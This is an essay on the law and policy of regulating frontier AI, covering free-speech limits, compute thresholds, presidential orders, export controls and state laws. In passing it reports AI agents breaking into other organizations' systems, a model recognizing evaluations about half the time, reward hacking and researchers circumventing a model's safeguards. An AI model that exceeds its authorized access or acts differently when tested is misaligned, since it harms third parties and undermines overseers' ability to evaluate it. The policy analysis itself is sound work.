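The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and scientists often express their ideas in papers and computer code. The government tested this protection in the 1990s, when it required export licences for strong encryption software. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that it also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Opponents printed the code of an encryption method on T-shirts.

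Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, two to one. The majority held that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to communicate ideas. It treated the licensing system as an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that lets officials stop speech before it occurs, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and the system did not provide prompt court review. But the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew that opinion. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the court issued a new decision, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

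Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed book chapter that contained code, but needed a licence to export the software electronically. In April 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down the export rules, which had changed by then, but sent the case back to the lower court. It also said the government may regulate what code does if the rule serves an important interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. In 2001 another appeals court used similar reasoning to uphold an order that barred a magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs.

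A ban on publishing AI papers or source code would be the hardest rule to defend. The government would have to justify silencing researchers in advance, as it tried to do with *The Progressive*. The law is less clear for a trained model's parameters. *Junger* protects code partly because programmers can read it, and nobody can read billions of numbers in the same way. But researchers also share parameters so that others can study a model and check their results.

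A limit on training runs would leave companies free to publish, so the government could present it as a rule about operating computers. Developers could answer that training is how they create new information, and the Supreme Court said in 2011 that creating information is speech. Neither *Bernstein* nor *Junger* dealt with this question. A limit based only on computing power seems much easier to defend than one that forbids training on particular ideas, though the government would still need good evidence of danger. A licence granted at an official's discretion would raise the same problem as the encryption rules. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about that kind of power and give an example of its use, the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

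A duty to disclose forces a company to speak. Courts generally allow the government to require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product, but they are stricter when it requires opinions. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because this forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could similarly argue that a published assessment of catastrophic risk is an opinion. It would have a much weaker case against having to tell an agency in confidence how much computing power it had used, or that one of its models had broken into another company's systems.

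## Can a law pick out the research it means to cover?

A company has to be able to tell whether a law on AI research applies to it. Scherer, whose 2016 article described the "regulatory vacuum" around AI, thought that regulating AI before it caused harm would be unusually difficult because AI research can be discreet, diffuse, discrete and opaque.

"Discreet" means that the work needs little visible equipment. Inspectors can easily find a nuclear plant, but Scherer pointed out that someone could contribute to an AI project from a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. This is no longer true of frontier training. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model in the billions of dollars, and counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips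 for three months, if each chip did 400 trillion useful operations per second. A run ten times larger would need at least 200,000 chips, according to an estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

"Diffuse" means that the people on a project can be far apart and belong to different organizations. Scherer's example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning software. On one day in April 2015, nine people in countries including Switzerland, France and India made 19 changes to it. But a frontier developer's researchers mostly work for one company, so a law can regulate them through their employer. Scherer also warned that a company could easily move its research abroad, which is harder when the research depends on enormous data centers.

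"Discrete" means that people can design the parts of a system separately, without coordinating. This is still a serious problem with open-weight models. One company may train the model, a second may fine-tune it, and a third may connect it to tools that let it send emails or run programs. The result may be dangerous even if none of them intended it.

"Opaque" means that outsiders cannot easily see how a system works. Frontier research is much harder to inspect than a car, whose roughly 30,000 parts fit together in ways mechanics understand. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the evaluation group METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR learned this only because Anthropic invited it in, and Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence, partly to avoid giving rivals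 a roadmap. A regulator can find a data center from the street but cannot tell whether the chips inside are training one huge model, running a thousand small experiments or answering customers' questions.

### Scherer's certification law

Scherer still thought regulation could work, partly because large corporations were doing more and more of the research. He proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act that would rely on lawsuits instead of bans:

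1. Congress states the law's goals, such as keeping AI safe and under human control, and creates an agency staffed by specialists. The agency writes a definition of AI, which Congress has to ratify.
2. A developer tests its system in a closed environment under the agency's rules. These might forbid tests on networked computers, on robots, or on systems above a certain level of computing power.
3. The developer applies for a certificate and hands over its complete source code and test results. The agency runs its own tests, and may certify the system only for certain uses.
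4. If a certified system injures someone, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that somebody designed, made or operated it carelessly. If the companies involved cannot pay, the victim can claim the rest from a fund that the agency runs.
5. If an uncertified commercial system injures someone, the companies behind it are strictly liable, so the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The victim can also collect the full amount from any one of them.

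If an uncertified system caused $10 million in damage and its developer was bankrupt, the victim could collect the full amount from a shop that sold the system, and the shop would then have to sue the other companies for their share. Shops would be reluctant to sell uncertified systems even though the law allowed it. This liability rule handles discrete development well because the victim does not have to work out which contributor was at fault.

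The proposal works less well for research. Tests that followed the agency's rules would be exempt from strict liability, so after the Hugging Face break-in, the first dispute would have been over whether OpenAI's test had followed those rules. Strict liability also does little to deter a company from risking damage far beyond what it could pay. Scherer acknowledged that something like the FDA's approval of new drugs might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

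### Where later laws draw the line

Scherer left the hardest question, what counts as AI, to the agency. Later lawmakers mostly avoided it by using numbers.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large training runs, before they begin | Capable models from efficient developers |
| Cost of training a model | Expensive runs | The same capability once it becomes cheap |
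| Company revenue | Companies with large sales | Rich laboratories that sell nothing yet |
| Company spending on AI | Well-funded laboratories, with or without a product | Small teams that modify someone else's model |
| Measured capability | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that nobody tests for |

The 2023 presidential order, SB 53 and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, all use a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The main advantage of using compute is that a developer can estimate the total before training starts, so a law can require a report or a security plan before the model exists. Tests of a model's abilities can't be run that early.

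Lawmakers often add a financial threshold to a compute threshold to spare small companies. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered new models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act has two upper tiers, based on revenue and AI development spending over three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, and a "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

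### How a compute threshold erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the compute needed for a given capability after *t* years is:

compute needed = original compute ÷ *g*^*t*

Estimates of *g* vary. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute a program needed to recognize images as well as AlexNet, a system from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7 a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a later estimate of about three a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about six a year after putting many different tests on a single scale so that they could compare models that had no tests in common.

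| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after three years for a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 2 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 |

In the last case, a developer would need about 150 H100 chips for three months instead of 32,000. That is a small order for a cloud provider, so training a model with that capability would again be hard to notice.

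A public contest shows the effect on a very small scale. Volunteers compete to train a simple language model to a fixed standard on the same hardware. Between May 2024 and early 2026 they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People all trying to speed up one small task will probably progress faster than the field as a whole, so the contest is weak evidence about frontier models.

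A threshold based on the cost of a training run becomes outdated even faster, because hardware gets cheaper too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hardware improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year for the same price. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, that would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $210,000 in three years.

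How much this matters depends on the law's purpose. If Congress wants to monitor the most advanced models at any given time, it can let the law stop covering older capabilities, and may even want to raise the threshold as training runs grow. If it is worried about a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, that danger remains when newer models appear. Better defenses might reduce the danger, but the threshold would not measure that reduction.

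The FRONTIER Act is meant to serve both purposes. It requires the official in charge to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, accounting for advances in efficiency. But the official may only raise the thresholds. If a dangerous capability became possible with a tenth of the compute, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

Lowering the threshold every year would cause a different problem, because the law would come to cover many models, most of them harmless. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 was far less capable than current models. A threshold of 4.6 × 10^23 would cover a model with 10 billion parameters and 7.7 trillion training tokens, which many startups could easily train. A regulator would have to examine many such models to find the few that deserved attention.

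### Leading models below the threshold

By December 2026, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP was already missing some of the best models. Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that these included models that had advanced the frontier. Another founder, Sam McCandlish, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute use, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. If specialists who follow the industry could not estimate these totals correctly, a regulator without access to the company's records would probably do no better.

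Whether a law covers a model also depends on which compute the law counts. Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run. A model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of initial training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26 and be covered. If Kaplan's figures left out the later stages, some Claude models could be over the threshold after all. McCandlish evidently thinks they are under it, because he used the figures to argue that a 10^26 threshold can miss capable models.

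Distillation is a bigger gap. Suppose a company spends 3 × 10^26 FLOP training one model, then uses its answers to train a smaller one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The statutory wording counts the compute a developer uses to change an earlier model, but the smaller model is arguably a new one, in which case the compute used to train the larger model probably would not count. Neither text counts the compute a model uses while working on a problem, although longer reasoning can greatly improve its answers.

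Anthropic could still be a "frontier developer" under SB 53, since one training run above the threshold is enough to qualify. But the requirements for transparency reports and assessments of internal use apply to frontier models, so a company could have to produce them for a large model but not for a smaller, more capable one.

A lower compute threshold alone might not have brought the Hugging Face break-in under regulation, although McCandlish blamed the threshold for leaving it out. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under that law, a company has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

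Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, but a lower threshold would not solve the problem for long. A tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or about 25 months if it improves threefold.

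### Measuring what a model can do

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on shared safety limits based partly on a different measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before and, unlike compute, reflects better algorithms. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gave figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models.

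But a limit based on loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which has become a major source of progress. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on the index, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A rule that applied below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also worried that such a limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing the task. Companies also measure loss on different collections of text, so a regulator would need a common test to compare their models.

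Even so, loss may be better than compute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who called it "directionally much better than just compute".

Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and evidence of how much AI is speeding up research. He also wants outside evaluators working inside the companies. This approach is much closer to what lawmakers are worried about, but it is hard to write into a statute as a fixed number because tests go out of date. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on a popular test of academic knowledge in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. Understanding AI explained that scores then stopped rising near 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contained errors. A legal threshold of 80% would have picked out the most advanced models in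 2023, but soon afterwards it would have covered many ordinary ones too.

A capability threshold can also give companies a reason to test less thoroughly, if a positive result brings expensive duties. And some models can now recognize tests, as Astra did about half the time. Lawmakers could weaken the incentive to test less by using compute or spending to decide which companies must run the tests, and the results to decide what else those companies must do. An agency would still have to choose the tests and update them often.

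### Regulating the company instead

In 2025 Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argued that frontier AI law should focus on the companies that build the models. They suggested choosing which companies to cover by how much they spend on AI research and development. Accountants already measure this spending, and a company cannot easily hide billions of dollars from its investors and tax authorities. The total also includes experiments, failed runs and work on better algorithms, which a threshold for a single model can miss.

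Many important precautions apply to a whole company. A laboratory has one security team, one process for handling incidents and one set of managers who decide whether to use a new model internally. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. SB 53 lets covered companies design many of their own safety practices, so the state learns much less about what a company is doing if the law leaves it out.

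Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act fully adopts this approach. Both use company size to narrow the group of developers that have passed 10^26 FLOP. Neither would cover an extremely rich company that never trained a model above that threshold, however capable its models were. Congress could fix this by covering any company that met either a spending test or a compute test. That would have covered Anthropic's efficient models without requiring anyone to guess how fast algorithms will improve.

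New entrants are harder to cover. A laboratory that spent $3 billion of its investors' money on research but sold nothing would not count as "large" under the FRONTIER Act, which requires revenue as well as spending. Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded in 2024 by one of OpenAI's founders, raised about $3 billion in its first year without selling a product. A test based on spending alone would cover such a laboratory once it had spent the money, but not a small team that reached the same capability for much less money. The Act does count the revenue and spending of affiliates, which makes it harder for a large company to avoid coverage by splitting itself up.

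Open-weight models are the hardest case for a company-based law, because the people who download and modify them may have almost no revenue or research budget. Congress could require large American developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing its weights. Enforcing that rule against Z.ai or Moonshot in China would be much harder, and Congress could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

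## How far have presidents gone without Congress?

Between 2017 and December 2026, presidents put binding duties directly on frontier developers in the United States only twice, both times briefly. President Biden required some developers to report on training and testing from early 2024 until January 2025. In June 2026, the Trump administration required Anthropic to get a license before giving foreigners access to two of its models, but withdrew the requirement 18 days later. Export controls on chips have lasted much longer, but they limit what companies can supply abroad. No president has required a company to get permission before training a model at home.

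| Step | Did it bind private developers? | Statute used | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, October 2022 | Yes, but only on supply abroad | Export Control Reform Act | In force, after many changes |
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | No | None | No formal end |
| Order 14110, October 2023 | Yes, a duty to report | Defense Production Act | Revoked in January 2025 |
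| Model-weight rule, January 2025 | It would have, for exports | Export Control Reform Act | Not enforced |
| Order 14179, January 2025 | No | None | In force |
| Order of June 2, 2026 | No | None | In force |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 12, 2026 | Yes, a license requirement | Export Control Reform Act | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | None | First deadlines on December 31 |

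### Export controls on chips and model weights

In his first term President Trump gave instructions on AI only to the government, and placed no new duties on private developers. In February 2019 he told agencies to make AI research a priority, and in December 2020 he set principles for their own use of AI. The White House budget office also advised agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hold back innovation.

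The first binding step came on October 7, 2022, when the Commerce Department began to require a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A chip needed a license if it calculated fast enough and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Commerce included the second test because a large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly send each other results. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its A100 chip but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Commerce dropped the data-exchange test a year later, and the A800 then needed a license too.

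An American company could still buy any number of these chips and train any model on them in the United States. The rule affected American developers mainly if they wanted to put chips in a restricted country.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If all of them performed like an H100, they could complete about 27 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once in three months. But none had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China. Chinese developers had also been renting restricted chips in data centers outside China, and Commerce issued an interim rule against this on November 16.

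In its last week, the Biden administration tried to extend export controls from chips to AI models. A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. The new rule would have required a license to send abroad the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. Training a model in the United States would still have needed no license.

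Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13 Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. Repealing a regulation is slow, but an agency can stop enforcing one almost overnight. A final regulation is therefore less secure against a change of president than it looks, at least where only the government can enforce it.

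### The promises of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. They also promised to share information about risks, let outsiders report flaws, help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, publish their models' capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI on major social problems. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

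The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. There was no penalty for breaking them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed rubric to score the public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero.

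These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero, and companies have good reasons to hide security details from thieves. Several of the 16, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were also not trying to build the most capable general-purpose models, so the average is a poor guide to the leading laboratories. The study is much better evidence that outsiders could not check the promises. The public mostly had to trust what the companies said about weight security, which matters both before and after a model's release.

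### What Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of this very long order told agencies what to study, write or buy. One section put duties on companies, and it applied to three things:

- models trained with more than 10^26 operations
- models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- groups of connected computers in one data center with a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second.

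The last figure is roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips. At full speed, a cluster that fast would take 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations. At 40% of full speed, which is more realistic, it would take about a month.

A company developing a covered model, or intending to, had to tell Commerce about its training plans, who held the weights and how it protected them. It also had to hand over the results of its safety tests, including attempts to make the model misbehave. These duties applied during development, even if the company never planned to release the model. Owners of covered clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

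The legal basis was section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." Anyone who willfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A frontier developer could easily pay the fine but would have reason to fear prosecution. Section 705 only covers collecting information, so Biden could not have used it to stop a training run, even if the information was alarming.

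Critics, including Republicans in Congress, argued that Biden was stretching a Korean War statute about military supplies to cover ordinary commercial research. Supporters could reply that the act allows the government to study the industries that national defense depends on, and that Commerce had long used it to survey other industries. Supporters seem to have the better case for a questionnaire, but no court ruled on the issue while the order was in force.

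### What companies reported

The White House announced on January 29, 2024, that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report, especially on their safety tests. Commerce later described a pilot survey it had conducted that year. It did not publish the answers, and the statute restricts releasing confidential business information. Outsiders therefore don't know how many companies reported or whether officials learned anything useful.

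Companies may have had few models to report. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model when Biden signed the order, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the general threshold of 10^26. But companies also had to report plans to exceed that threshold. The biological threshold was easier to reach. In June 2024, the startup EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the biological threshold.

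On September 11, 2024, Commerce proposed a regulation that would have required companies to report every quarter whether they planned to start a covered training run or acquire a covered cluster within the next six months. Any company with such plans would then have received questions from Commerce and had 30 days to answer them. Commerce expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

The public could comment until October 11. Trump, whose party had promised to repeal the order, won the election less than four weeks later, and the Biden administration left office without a final regulation. Commerce had also proposed in January 2024 to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their computers, but it did not finish that rule either. The order's reporting requirement ended when Trump revoked the order.

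Agreements with individual companies did not depend on the duty to report, and they survived the order's revocation. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the office CAISI in June 2025. By June 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to let it review new models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. CAISI can test a model and tell the company about problems, but it cannot delay the release.

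### The change of direction in 2025

On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. He told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or cancel whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. They had 180 days to write a plan.

The resulting AI Action Plan, published that July, had more than 90 recommendations. Most were about promoting AI, for instance through faster permits for data centers and more exports of American technology. But the administration also wanted CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, and it wanted more research on how models work and how to control them. The plan did not require developers to cooperate. In December Trump signed another order, 14365, aimed at state AI laws.

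### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials began to consider reviewing such models before release. An early, unsigned draft order would have made the review mandatory.

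A later draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model. Trump called off the signing in May because he worried that the order would weaken the American lead over China. On June 2 he signed a version with a limit of 30 days, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* sets out the process, which agencies had 60 days to work out in detail:

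1. A developer chooses to submit a model for evaluation.
2. Officials measure its hacking abilities with a classified test. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model."
3. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Trump's order has no criteria for the choice.

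A developer cannot know in advance exactly where the threshold lies, because the test is secret. The threshold is based only on hacking, so a model that is dangerous in another way, such as by helping people make biological weapons, could fall below it. The 30 days come just before release, so the process does not restrict how a company trains the model or uses it internally.

The order worried people for opposite reasons. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use a role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Tom's Hardware described as barring defense contractors from using its technology. OpenAI wanted more regulation, and published a paper the same day asking for mandatory testing by CAISI, independent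 audits and protection for whistleblowers.

A clause in the order says that "nothing in this section" authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing new models. It does not take away powers that an agency already has under a statute, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days later. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* therefore goes too far when it calls the order "an explicit prohibition" on mandatory licensing.

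### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell one company that it needs a license for particular exports without first publishing a general rule. The letter covered the Mythos models and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards that Anthropic had released publicly a few days earlier.

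A US company had warned senior officials that researchers could get around the model's safeguards and reach its full hacking abilities, according to public reports cited in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to such concerns.

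The export control required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use the models. This included its own foreign employees in the United States, much as under the 2016 rule on "deemed exports." The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. It said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including its American customers.

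The legal basis was shaky. Lutnick cited the 2018 act, which lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about exports that might end up with foreign military intelligence. Commerce had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Its regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

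Lutnick also treated remote use of a model as an export, even though the customer never received a copy. Commerce had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that indicated otherwise, and companies had relied on them for years. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked it. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's letter applied to the whole world. The strongest point in his favor was the fact that a foreign intelligence service could plainly have used a model so good at hacking.

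Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. Congress has exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual court review, so a challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew all the controls on June 30, apparently before any court had ruled on them. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of future models, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic also promised the government access to models before release and added new filters against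 hacking requests. The filters were cautious at first and sent some routine programming questions to an older model, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*.

Within a month of a voluntary order, a company had accepted early government access as part of a settlement. *License To Model* describes the voluntary process as backed by the threat of export controls, and other developers had reason to see it that way. Even a company that expected to win in court could lose its customers for weeks before a judge ruled. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI with a similar letter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he did not like "the government picking the customers."

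### An unpublished framework and a new accord

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said that by July the administration had begun to decide which companies and agencies could use the latest frontier models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts may be accurate, since a developer can follow an official request without receiving formal approval. Anyone who loses access as a result has no formal decision to challenge in court.

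The White House finished the testing framework by early August but did not publish it. On September 10 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still confidential and had no release date. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that it took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted Astra, the model its outside testers could not declare safe, only because Altman chose to mention it. He called the process "productive." The Center for Democracy and Technology urged the White House to publish the framework.

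This secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the reviews work. Officials have a good reason to hide the details of a hacking test, because developers could train their models to do well on it and attackers could learn from it. But that reason does not justify hiding which companies took part, what they agreed to do, or how many models needed changes.

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had got into other organizations' systems, Trump turned to the companies again. On September 29 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord with four layers of control:

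- Each company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and deployment, including whether they might break into outside systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- Outside auditors or evaluators assess the safeguards.
- An independent committee of the company's board reviews the reports.

Unlike the June order, the accord explicitly covers training. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* notes that it has no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding." Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it created no new regulatory requirements. On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and put no obligations on companies.

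The accord could still have some legal effect, but only if somebody brought a case. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. In a negligence case, an injured person might argue that a careful developer would have hired an outside auditor, because its main competitors had promised to. The FTC could also treat a false public claim about following the accord as deceptive.

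On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) lists the FTC chairman among its other leaders. But nothing the White House had released by then gave the group a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

The group did start to set deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the six companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they would have minimum standards for their internal controls in place and aim to have a board committee review their compliance. None of the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. If the companies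 keep the findings private, outsiders will have the same trouble checking these promises as Wang and colleagues had with the 2023 ones.

The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations over time. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, but Clayton has said his group will examine existing law and consider what Congress could do.

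## What do the state laws on frontier AI require?

By December 2026 California, New York and Illinois had each passed a law aimed specifically at frontier developers. The laws require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, but these developers do not need a state's approval before they train or release a model. California's legislature had earlier passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

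### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text covered new models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and tampering, write a detailed safety plan, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Cloud companies had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access.

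Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm" or help someone else cause it. Such harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not go ahead. This rule covered internal use, so a company could not have used a dangerous unreleased model in its own research.

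The attorney general could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation hurt people, damaged property or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, supported the bill. Supporters argued that it mostly required what the leading companies had already promised the White House in 2023, and that its thresholds exempted startups. Anthropic asked for changes and got several, including limits on penalties where no harm had occurred. It then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

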